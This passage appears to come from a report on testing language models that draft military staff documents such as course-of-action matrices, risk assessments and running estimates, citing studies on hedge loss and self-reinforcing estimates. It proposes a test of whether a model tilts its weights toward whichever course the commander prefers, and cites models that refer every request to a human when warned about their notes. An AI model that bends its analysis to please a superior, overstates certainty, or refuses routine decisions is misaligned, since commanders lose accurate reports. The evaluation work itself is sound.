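|---|---|---|---|---|
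| A | 40 | 10 | 200 | 250 |
| B | 50 | 8 | 100 | 280 |
| C | 140 | 12 | – | 0 |

Course C is the worst on both criteria, but adding it changes the recommendation from A to B. A difference of 10 casualties is worth the full 100 points before weighting when only A and B are compared, but only 10 points once C's 140 casualties widen the range. The evaluator should therefore remove each losing course in turn and recalculate the scores.

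*Criteria chosen after the favourite* are harder to detect in the finished document, because the criteria appear above the ratings either way. Under Army doctrine the staff recommends the criteria and the commander approves them, and the Marine Corps Association planning guide lists them as an input to the war game, so they should exist before anyone compares results. When a language model writes the whole comparison in one response, nothing separates these steps. The evaluator can separate them by asking for criteria and weights in one session, based only on the mission and the commander's guidance, and having a fresh session rate the courses against them. If A wins under the original draft's criteria but loses under these, the original criteria deserve a closer look.

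A more direct test is to tell the model in one version of the prompt that the commander prefers A, and in another that the commander prefers B. Under the Army's rules for war games, officers must not let "what the commander wants" influence the analysis, or defend a course because they developed it. If the weights shift toward whichever course the commander prefers, the model is breaking the first rule. Having one model develop the courses and another rate them would help with the second.

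Brender's method partly guards against choosing criteria late, because its criteria are the mission's main risks, which the staff identifies before it develops any courses. But he leaves the size of the weights to the planner and recommends two to four criteria, preferably three. The Army Chemical Review article reports that over-weighting is most common with three or fewer criteria. When a staff ranks two courses on three criteria with weights of 2, 1 and 1, the course that ranks first on the heaviest criterion will at least tie, even if it ranks second on the other two.

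*Order effects* are the easiest to measure. The evaluator presents the same courses in every possible order (two orders for two courses, six for three) and rotates the labels, since "course 1" may sound like the favourite. Suppose the model ranks A first in 18 of 20 drafts when the prompt lists it first, but in only 9 of 20 when the prompt lists it second. Listing A first then raises its share by 45 percentage points, and the average of the two shares, about 68%, is the fairer figure.

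### From two words to one rating

Risk assessments compress judgments further. Under the Army's method, which Army Techniques Publication (ATP) 5-19 governs, the staff picks one word for a hazard's probability and another for its severity, then reads the rating from a grid. An Army course text prints the grid as a *Risk Assessment Matrix*:

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
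|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Marginal | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Twenty combinations become four ratings, which staffs often show as colours. Five quite different combinations are rated "Medium", so a reader who sees only the colour can't tell what the probability was.

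Even the probability words are vague. Morgan State University's *Risk Assessment Worksheet* uses the same five and defines them without percentages. "Occasional", for example, means "sporadic or intermittent occurrences". Such definitions suit accidents in a fleet of trucks, which happen many times a year, but not this river crossing, which a brigade makes once. Other scales use numbers, but these differ from ordinary usage. AcqNotes' *Risk Reporting Matrix*, which is for buying military equipment, has a sample scale in which "likely" means 50%, although many readers would take it to mean more. An evaluator has to find out which scale a document uses before assigning a probability to its words.

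The Joint Staff's method has four levels of probability, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and four of consequence, from "minor" to "extreme". Assessors plot the two on a graph with curved bands for low, moderate, significant and high risk. Different combinations can get the same rating. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 3105.01B* (2023), which a later edition has replaced, rates both a very likely event with minor consequences and a very unlikely event with extreme consequences as moderate risks. The manual therefore calls for assessors to report both levels along with the rating.

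In the river example, the risk that the enemy opens the dam has an expected loss of 8. Suppose there is also a 0.90 chance that some trucks get stuck in mud, with a loss of 2 if they do. The expected loss from the mud is then 1.8. Both risks could be rated "moderate", but the commander might accept the risk of mud and delay the whole operation because of the dam.

The rating also leaves out the quality of the evidence. The manual allows assessors to weigh confidence, meaning the strength of the information, the assumptions behind it and the gaps in it, and suggests picturing a risk as an ellipse on the graph instead of a point, but a coloured box can't show this. To measure what is lost, an evaluator could show one group of officers only the colour, a second the two words, and a third the words with the evidence, then ask each officer for a probability. If the first group's answers range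 from 0.05 to 0.60, the colour isn't conveying a probability.

### Residual risk

A draft can understate residual risk, the risk that remains after the planned measures, by assuming that every measure will be carried out and will work.

Take the one-in-four chance that the far bank is too soft for tanks. The draft proposes laying metal trackway and lowers the probability from "occasional" to "unlikely". With critical severity, this moves the rating from High to Low. But suppose there is a 0.75 chance that the trackway reaches the bank in time, and a 0.80 chance that it holds if it does. The remaining risk is

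0.25 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.80) = 0.10

If officers who read "Low" put the chance of trouble at 0.03 when it is actually 0.10, trouble is more than three times as likely as they believe, even though the difference is only 0.07.

For each measure, an evaluator can ask whether someone has the job and equipment to carry it out, what evidence shows that it works, and whether it reduces probability, severity or both. Trackway makes tanks less likely to sink but doesn't reduce the harm if they do, so the severity rating should stay the same. The evaluator should also check whether the draft assigns the same resource to two tasks at once. A single engineer company can't lay trackway and repair the bridge at the same time, even if each row of the assessment looks reasonable alone.

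Evaluators can add a measure that would not reduce the risk, such as "leaders will emphasise caution", and ask the model to rate the residual risk again. If the rating falls, the model is responding to the presence of a measure rather than its effect.

Small risks add up just as doubtful assumptions do, so a plan with ten risks rated "Low" can still be dangerous. The Joint Staff manual warns that overall risk can be higher than the sum or average of its parts when causes interact.

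### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 paper by Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known critique of risk matrices. Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He showed that when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

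The Army's grid can produce such an error, depending on what numbers the words stand for. Suppose a "seldom, catastrophic" hazard has a probability of 0.02 and a loss of 50, and a "likely, marginal" hazard has a probability of 0.60 and a loss of 5. Their expected losses are 1 and 3, but the grid rates the first hazard High and the second Medium.

Whether that is a mistake depends on whether expected loss is the right measure. A commander can replace a few trucks but not a battalion, so it may be reasonable to worry more about the rare catastrophe. That reasoning addresses only part of the criticism, because the grid applies the same preference to every commander without showing how strong it is.

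Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, replied in *What's Right with Risk Matrices?* that the matrices are convenient, help people prioritise with some consistency, and prompt discussion that is often more useful than the rating. Naval Safety Command's *Risk Management Guide* (2026) also leaves room for discussion, describing risk assessment as a qualitative process that incorporates the commander's judgment, with numbers for probability and severity where relevant. Cox himself asked for caution and a careful explanation of the judgments built into a matrix.

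The argument that a risk grid is useful because it prompts discussion is much weaker when a language model fills in the grid, because no officers have argued over whether the hazard is "seldom" or "occasional". An evaluator should ask the model for the probability and loss behind each rating and score those estimates. The briefing can still show the colour rating as a summary.

### Nine models choosing words for known probabilities

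Asking a model for numbers helps only if it can then put them into suitable words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this with nine models in July 2026. Each prompt contained 100 probability estimates, presented as a forecasting system's output and scattered around a central value between 0.05 and 0.95. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

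The researchers combined ten central values with ten amounts of scatter, giving 100 cases. They placed each case in six scenarios, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations, and ran each version ten times at each of ten temperatures (a setting that controls randomness), for a total of 60,000 prompts per model.

*Consistency* was how often repeated answers to the same prompt matched. The study's *calibration* score has a narrower meaning than the usual one, since it measures whether stronger words went with higher values:

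Score = share of pairs in the right order × log(words used) / log(7)

Ties count as half, and the second factor penalises models that use only a few of the seven phrases.

| Model | Calibration, likelihood | Calibration, uncertainty | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
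| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4 was very good at choosing words to express likelihood. Its choices had an average error of 0.08 against published probability ranges for the phrases, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for the other eight models. All nine tended to overstate likelihood, GPT-5.4 by only 0.01 on average.

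To express uncertainty, every model relied on a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving the models the central value and a measure of the scatter didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to choose the words, not to work out the statistics.

The low uncertainty scores probably exaggerate the models' failure. A model that used only two of the seven phrases, in perfect order, would score log(2)/log(7) = 0.36, almost the same as GPT-5.4. The scatter was also never very large. Its standard deviation ranged from about 2 to 7 percentage points for central values near the middle of the scale, so "completely uncertain" would have been an odd description of any of these forecasts. Rescoring the answers against the variance of the forecasts raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. But with five phrases instead of seven, no model scored above 0.24 for uncertainty.

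Most of the models were small, and newer ones have since surpassed GPT-5.4. The test was in English and used invented forecasts and a fixed list of phrases. The models had to make two choices instead of writing a full risk assessment. They were also given the probabilities. A model doing staff work usually has to estimate these from reports, and its estimates could be wrong before it puts them into words.

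GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent but scored low. It gave the same uncertainty phrase every time, whether or not the phrase fitted. Similarly, if a model drafted a decision matrix 20 times and produced the same ranking each time, that would not show that the ranking is sound.

An evaluator could adapt the design to staff work by telling the model in two versions of a task that there is a 0.25 chance of soft ground, basing the estimate on twenty soil samples in one version and a single aerial photograph in the other. The two risk assessments should use the same probability word but describe the evidence differently.

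## Tracking confidence across updates of a running estimate

A staff section revises its running estimate every few hours, usually by editing the last version. Judgments that nobody revisits stay in the text while the situation changes, and any summary or rewrite can drop a caveat. When a language model revises the estimate, it reads its own earlier text alongside the new reports and can treat an earlier guess as evidence. Each version may be a fair revision of the one before, yet by the sixth the estimate may make much stronger claims than the original reports support.

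### The Command and General Staff College practicum

Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a two-week exercise at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which a language model worked from its own earlier output. Sixty-one students played the staff of a division crossing a river. The faculty had only one officer, from the medical service, to play the corps headquarters above it, so the model did much of that job, writing updates on the enemy, damage reports and guidance for the students.

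The faculty fed the model's summaries back into the system for reference. By the third day, the model was projecting the enemy's order of march, tempo and objectives five days ahead. Intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, averaged 20. Thad Weist, the instructor who wrote the article, calls this compounding effect the exercise's most significant discovery.

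The practicum did not measure accuracy. Accuracy would have been hard to measure because the model also generated the enemy situation, so a projection could come true because the same model wrote the later update. The extra detail may have been better analysis or an elaboration of the model's own guesses. Weist warns of plausible but wrong threat projections and "voluminous but shallow products". To score five-day projections, an evaluator would need an exercise in which people control the enemy and don't see the model's forecasts.

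### How often rewriting removes doubt

Experiments outside the military have measured how repeated rewriting changes hedges. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. A judge model was given each rewrite and its source, unlabeled, and picked the one that sounded more certain. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the consensus of human raters, compared with 0.34 for the average individual rater.

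The radiology sentences are the closer match to a running estimate because they describe a particular case and contain many hedges. When the models simply paraphrased them, 24% to 38% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the source. Across the two radiology tasks, four of the five models raised certainty at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

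Each model then paraphrased its own output repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty hardly changed. On the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round. An evaluator therefore can't use the change in an estimate's certainty after one round to predict the change after five.

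Adding three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, cut the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the certainty of the original only from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining errors were split about evenly between too much certainty and too little, so the average shift was small. A small average shift doesn't help a commander if the estimate adds doubt about the near bank and removes doubt about the far bank.

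Changes were much rarer when the models rewrote whole radiology reports, occurring in 2% to 5% of sentences. But Belem and colleagues have not yet validated their document-level measure against human judgments.

A change of tense can also remove doubt. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity, put a past result in the present tense or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of these changes, the change of tense matters most in an estimate. The river-crossing draft, for example, presented an old sighting of the tank reserve as its current position.

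For medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries. Some models generalised more often when asked to be accurate. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries under a simple prompt and 80 when it was told to avoid inaccuracies. Newer models have replaced all ten models tested, so these rates may not hold for current tools.

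Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalisations at the least random setting, whereas Belem and colleagues found more distortion there. Because these results conflict, an evaluator should test a model at the setting the staff will use.

### Caveat survival

*Caveat survival* is the share of an estimate's original caveats that remain in a later version, leaving out those that new evidence has resolved. Nobody appears to have measured it in staff estimates. The procedure would be:

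1. List every caveat in the first version, with the claim it qualifies.
2. Have two officers read the reports that arrive before each update, without seeing the new version, and mark the caveats those reports resolve.
3. Check whether each remaining caveat is intact, weakened or missing.
4. Divide the number intact by the number that should remain.

Suppose the first version of an estimate has 20 caveats, and new reports resolve 5 of them by the sixth version. If 9 of the other 15 are still intact in the sixth version, the survival rate is 9 / 15 = 0.60. Dividing by all 20 would give 0.45 and penalise the model for removing caveats that the new reports had resolved.

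The "weakened" category is necessary because capable models may damage a text without deleting much of it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage from two weaker models over repeated edits, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Most of the rest was altered content. For example, an edit might change "Engineers have not reached the far bank" to "engineers will confirm the far bank", which mentions the same subject but implies the answer is known.

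The evaluator should also report separately whether caveats survive in the conclusions, since a 20-page estimate can keep all its caveats on pages the commander never reads.

To isolate the effect of rewriting, the evaluator can run several updates with only routine matters, such as ammunition counts. If a caveat about the enemy disappears during these updates, no new information justified removing it. The evaluator can also compare the running estimate with versions the model writes afresh from the full log of reports. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model that revised its notes after every problem fell to 52.6% on problems it had previously solved, while one that built its notes from the full set in a single update stayed at the ceiling. Those problems were puzzles, but the result is a good reason for a headquarters to try periodically rebuilding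 its estimate from the full log.

### When a model reads its own judgment as evidence

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same exam answers, labelled either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the measure, when the answers were labelled as the model's own.

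The closest published analogue to a running estimate comes from intensive care. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026), models repeatedly estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Across 4,580 updates, showing the main model its previous assessment made the new estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Average error also rose in all eight models tested.

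Zeng and Zhang then kept the patient's current data fixed and changed only the earlier estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. The main model forecast poorly even without its history (its Brier score was 0.281, worse than answering 50% every time), so a stronger model might depend less on what it wrote before.

A model can reasonably rely on an earlier judgment if it summarises reports the model can no longer see. To rule that out, an evaluator should include all the original reports in every prompt, with a confident version of the previous estimate in one run and a doubtful version in another. The previous estimate then adds no evidence, so any difference between the new estimates comes from the model counting its own judgment as evidence.

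### Inserting new reports

A second test adds one report between versions of the estimate and measures the change in the implied probability of a claim, such as that one infantry company defends the far bank. Either readers or a validated judge model assess the probability that each version implies.

| Inserted report | Example | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting | Scouts identify a second company there | A fall about as large as in experts' own estimates |
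| Irrelevant | A supply truck breaks down far to the rear | None |
| Duplicated | Division's summary repeats the drone crew's report | None |

Contradicting reports can make a model change its estimate too little or too much. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found that small open models changed their forecasts much less than human forecasters did after reading the news. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that models kept their first answers too often but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted those answers. The evaluator should also test a reversed version of the report, because good and bad news may have unequal effects. In Zeng and Zhang's study, strong signs of worsening raised estimates by 45 points, whereas matched signs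 of improvement lowered them by only 26.

The wording of the inserted report also affects the estimate. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same new information as something "you learned" or something "someone said". The "someone said" wording moved estimates 2 to 9 points less in 13 of 15 model configurations. If a summary drops "the drone crew reported", the model may therefore give the claim more weight at the next update than it did when the report first arrived.

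*Duplicates* are a particular danger in a headquarters, where one sighting can arrive through a unit's log, an intelligence summary and the last estimate. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested the effect of repeated reports using false claims about invented people. The model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% and 71%. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none and phi4 accepted 62%. An evaluator should therefore give the duplicate a new sender. The evaluator should also reword it in some trials, because Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims when the three reports were identical but all of them when the wording differed.

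A note that the identical reports were reprints of one story barely affected the two smaller models. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% of them after a single report. The note should have returned acceptance to 64%, so a provenance label can also make a model discount reports too much.

Two reports from one source are not always copies. If a drone crew makes a second pass over the river, its new report adds some evidence even though the same camera may repeat the same mistake. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out how much such reports should count, using reports that are each right 65% of the time. Applied to a claim that starts at 0.50, with three reports that all support it, their weights give:

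| Relationship between the three reports | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.65 |
| Errors correlated at 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.74 |
| Independent errors | 0.86 |

Telling a model to count each source once is correct only for the case in the first row. In every case where the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction, and doing so moved their answers further from the correct probabilities. The evaluator should decide which row applies before scoring the model's reaction.

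### Withholding updates

The third test stops the flow of reports about one subject and checks whether the estimate shows its age. Suppose experts think the enemy's tank reserve has a 5% chance of leaving its position in any hour. The probability that it is still there is 0.95^*t* after *t* hours:

- 0.74 after 6 hours
- 0.54 after 12 hours
- 0.29 after 24 hours

If every version repeats "The tank reserve is 30 kilometres to the east" word for word and readers remain 90% sure of it, their overconfidence grows from 0.16 at the sixth hour to 0.61 at the twenty-fourth.

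*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) produced this failure with two products that store notes for language models between sessions. Early in each test conversation, someone mentioned that an employee called Alice had administrator access. When the conversation later mentioned that she had lost that access, both products updated their notes and the model granted none of her improper requests. When she lost it outside the conversation, both products' notes still stated her promotion as fact, with no sign of how old the information was. The model then granted 69% of her requests with one product and 75% with the other. Each condition had only four conversations, all constructed, so the contrast between conditions is more informative than the percentages.

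For each ageing claim, the evaluator should record whether the new version gives the time of the last report, states lower confidence, or includes a request for a new observation. The time of the last report is the minimum, since it lets the commander judge whether the claim still holds. The test also needs claims that age slowly, such as the width of the river, because otherwise a model could pass by marking everything as out of date. Kwon similarly found that warning models not to trust stored notes made them refer every request to a human, even when the notes were correct. The models decided correctly once they could check the notes against a reliable directory.

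A lack of reports can be evidence. If scouts are watching the road from the east and report nothing, the reserve has probably stayed where it was, but if their radio has failed, their silence means very little. The scenario should specify whether the radio is working, and a good estimate should treat the two cases differently.

### Comparing belief movement with uncertainty reduction

The tests so far need someone to judge what each report should have changed. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a check that needs only the sequence of probabilities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes:

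Movement = Σ (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)²

Uncertainty at any moment is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.50 and zero at 0 or 1. *Uncertainty reduction* is the initial uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

Suppose successive versions of an estimate imply probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 that the crossing will be secure by H+12:

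Movement = 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34

Reduction = (0.5 × 0.5) − (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.16

Movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average because rational forecasters don't expect their next probability to be higher or lower than their current one. If they expected it to be higher tomorrow, they would already have raised it today. For one update from *p* to *p*′, movement minus reduction simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′). Since the expected value of *p*′ is *p*, the expected difference is zero.

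The excess of 0.18 in this example proves nothing by itself, because the staff may have received good news, then bad, then good. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the point with someone watching two fair coin tosses and hoping for two heads. The initial probability is 0.25, so the uncertainty is 3/16. Total movement is 5/16 if the first toss is heads and 1/16 if it is tails, which averages to the initial 3/16. A single sequence is suspicious only if its movement is extreme. A rational forecaster starting at 0.50 has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07.

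An evaluator should therefore average the difference over many sequences, preferably from separate scenarios. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their standard test unless total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total would take about nine sequences like the one above, and detecting a small bias would take more.

If the estimates move more on average than their uncertainty falls, this suggests that they overreact to new reports or give too little weight to earlier evidence. Moving less suggests that they underreact or stay too close to the first estimate. When thousands of people forecast geopolitical events, their forecasts also moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell.

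Measurement error can also create an excess. If each probability has an independent error with standard deviation σ, every update adds about 2σ² to the movement. The judge model that Gani and colleagues used had a typical error of 0.14 on short texts. Errors of that size would add about 0.12 over three updates, two-thirds of the excess in the example, although any error that stayed the same across updates would cancel out. Averaging the answers of 20 readers would reduce the added movement to about 0.01 if those answers had a standard deviation of 0.20. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for such noise in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, which tracked five models choosing laboratory experiments. The models still overreacted to new data, most strongly at the first update.

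An estimate can pass the test and still be badly overconfident. If every version implies a probability of 0.90, movement and reduction are both zero. Adding the outcome as a final step of 0 or 1 makes the overconfidence detectable. If such claims come true 60% of the time, the last step has an average movement of 0.33 but a reduction of only 0.09.

Gradual hedge loss instead makes movement smaller than the fall in uncertainty. If an estimate drifts from 0.70 to 0.90 in four equal steps without new evidence, its movement is only 0.01 while its uncertainty falls by 0.12. It would take 300 such sequences to reach a total movement of 3, so caveat survival is the more practical test for slow drift.

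## Running an evaluation and reporting its results

To decide whether a staff should use a model, an evaluator has to apply several measures to the same documents, under rules fixed in advance, because a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it can keep its caveats through six updates of an estimate but leave out a flood that would ruin the plan. The test design below combines the earlier methods, but nobody appears to have run it on staff documents.

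### What American test guidance covers

Official guidance offers little help with implied confidence. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic military use, but it excludes generative AI until test methods mature. In its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, the department calls the testing of generative AI "still in its infancy" and leaves most of the subject to later releases. According to the department's undated web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, formally approved policy for this kind of testing "is not yet available".

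An executive order of July 2025 on "truth-seeking" AI directs federal agencies to buy language models that acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance to its buyers in support of the president's directives (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). But the order sets no measure of uncertainty, and a model could satisfy its wording by adding a caveat to every sentence.

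A congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always follow its own guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026 after "months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Security testing is necessary, but it doesn't show whether an officer who reads a draft will be too sure of it.

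### The test from start to finish

1. Write the scenarios, each with a packet of source reports.
2. Write about ten questions per scenario, each with a deadline and a definition of success, and have experts give reference probabilities based on the packet.
3. Try the scoring on a few pilot scenarios, correct what goes wrong, and freeze the rules.
4. Have each system write three documents per scenario, each in a new session, and keep all of them.
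5. Have officers write documents from some of the same packets.
6. Remove any clues to who wrote each document, shuffle them, and score them blind.
7. Average the results within each scenario, then compare the systems scenario by scenario.

Under the Pentagon's manual, independent test data must not overlap with the data used in development, and testers must not share it with the developers. The manual doesn't cover generative AI, but the rule is useful for the scenarios too, so the evaluator should not share the packets with vendors. About half of the important reports in the packets should be firm and half doubtful, so that a model can't do well by always asserting or always hedging.

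Experts may become more overconfident when they have to give numbers. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) had 208 national security officials answer 35 questions on foreign affairs. Some officials gave percentages, and others chose from seven phrases. Those who gave percentages had Brier scores 14% worse on average, mainly because their answers were more extreme. The gap shrank to between 6% and 11% when the researchers converted the phrases into numbers in other ways, and the two groups did not reliably differ among the better half of the officials. An evaluator still needs numbers, so it makes sense to choose experts who have done well on a short calibration test.

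The frozen rules should name the main measure, the judge model and its prompt, the passing thresholds, and the treatment of unfinished documents. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues froze their judge before it graded any benchmark brief. For every source document, they also recorded a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. In their results, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.428 with the nine briefs that its content filter cut off and 0.510 without them. The first score placed it eleventh out of twenty, while the second is close to the third-place score, so an evaluator who chose the rule for unfinished documents after seeing the results could largely choose the model's rank.

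Comparing the model's documents with officers' documents shows whether a fault is peculiar to the model. If people who read a system's documents are overconfident by 0.15, a commander will want to know whether the staff's own drafts leave readers any less overconfident. Since a full mission analysis takes too long, officers could write one-page recommendations for eight or ten of the scenarios, with the same packet and word limit as the model. After scoring each document, scorers should guess whether an officer or the model wrote it. If they guess right much more often than chance, the scoring wasn't really blind.

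### Screening a system and deciding to field it

Evaluators use a *screening* test to decide whether a system is worth more of their time. A *fielding decision* is about whether a staff should use the system in regular work.

| | Screening | Fielding decision |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | About 10 | 40 or more |
| Scoring | Mostly a judge model that officers have checked | Mostly officers |
| Main measures | Wording under firm and doubtful evidence, hardened reports, reversal rates | Readers' probabilities and decisions, omitted share, unstated assumptions, caveat survival |
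| Possible result | Reject, or test further | Approve or refuse for a named type of document |

The screening measures need few readers, so an evaluator can find out in a day whether a system's wording changes when a doubtful report replaces a confirmed one. A pass shows that the wording responds to the evidence, but not that the plan covers the enemy's main options or that commanders read the document correctly.

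A fielding decision also has to consider rare failures. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, because the errors of machine-learning systems often don't follow a predictable pattern. Suppose a system omits no ruinous danger in 40 scenarios. The true rate of such omissions could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.07

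at the usual 95% level. After ten clean scenarios, it could be as high as 0.26. Testers should therefore also hunt for failures, for instance by taking a scenario in which the system nearly missed a danger and making that danger harder to spot. They should report what they find separately, because a deliberate search doesn't show how often a failure would happen in normal use.

### Why scenarios are the sample

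Claims from the same scenario are not independent, because one misleading report can produce the same mistake in dozens of them. An evaluation with thirty documents of 50 claims each has 1,500 claims, but the documents may all come from only ten scenarios. If the gaps between implied and reference probability have a standard deviation of 0.30, treating the claims as independent would give an interval of about ±0.015. Intervals in the benchmark by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, which are calculated with the scenario as the unit, are about ±0.08 with ten scenarios.

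The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios, so forty would give

0.08 × √(10/40) = 0.04

Halving it again, to ±0.02, would take 160 scenarios. Writing more documents per scenario helps much less. Suppose the scenarios' underlying averages have a standard deviation of 0.12, and documents within a scenario have one of 0.08. With *n* scenarios and *k* documents for each, the margin of error is

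1.96 × √(0.12²/*n* + 0.08²/(*n* × *k*))

| Scenarios | Documents per scenario | Total documents | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30 | ±0.080 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | ±0.075 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | ±0.040 |

The scenarios also have to be different from each other. Forty river crossings with the names changed would mostly test river crossings.

Comparing two systems on the same scenarios makes better use of a small sample. If each system's score has a margin of ±0.08 and the scores are unrelated, the margin for the difference between them is ±0.11. But a scenario that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other. If their scores have a correlation of 0.7 across scenarios, the margin for the difference falls to about ±0.06.

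### Checking the judge on the right items

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set a sensible standard for their judge model. It had to agree with the majority of four planners at least as well as the planners agreed with each other, and it had to identify failed items with an F1 score of at least 0.80. GPT-5.6 met both conditions when all item types were pooled, but it agreed with the planners least on the most serious listed mistakes, which include hardening. An evaluator who relied on the pooled result would therefore overestimate the judge's reliability on those mistakes.

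Errors by the judge can hide real differences. Suppose a judge catches 90% of hardened claims but also flags 40% of sound ones. One system hardens 10% of uncertain reports and another hardens 30%. The judge would flag

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.45

of the first system's claims and 0.55 of the second's, which halves the difference between them and makes both look much worse than they are. If officers have measured the two error rates, the evaluator can recover the true share:

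True share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first system this gives (0.45 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.10. The correction works only if the error rates are well measured and similar for both systems, so officers should check claims from each one. A random sample might contain very few hardened claims, so they should check perhaps 100 claims that the judge flagged and 100 that it passed, without knowing which are which. The evaluator then weights the two groups by their actual shares of all claims.

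### How blanket hedging can win

The simplest way to improve an overconfidence score is to hedge everything. The following table compares two imaginary systems, one assertive and one hedging, on 400 claims from 40 scenarios. Half the claims have strong support, and 90% of those come true. The other half have weak support, and 30% of those come true. Readers of the assertive system's documents assign a probability of 0.95 to the well-supported claims and 0.55 to the weakly supported ones. The hedging system writes that the brigade "may be able to" do nearly everything, and its readers assign 0.55 to every claim.

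**Invented results for two imaginary systems**

| Measure | Better result | Assertive system | Hedging system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' average overconfidence | Near 0 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Calibration term | Lower | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Resolution | Higher | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier score | Lower | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Uncertain reports hardened | Lower | 20% | 1% |
| Firm reports hedged without reason | Lower | 4% | 85% |
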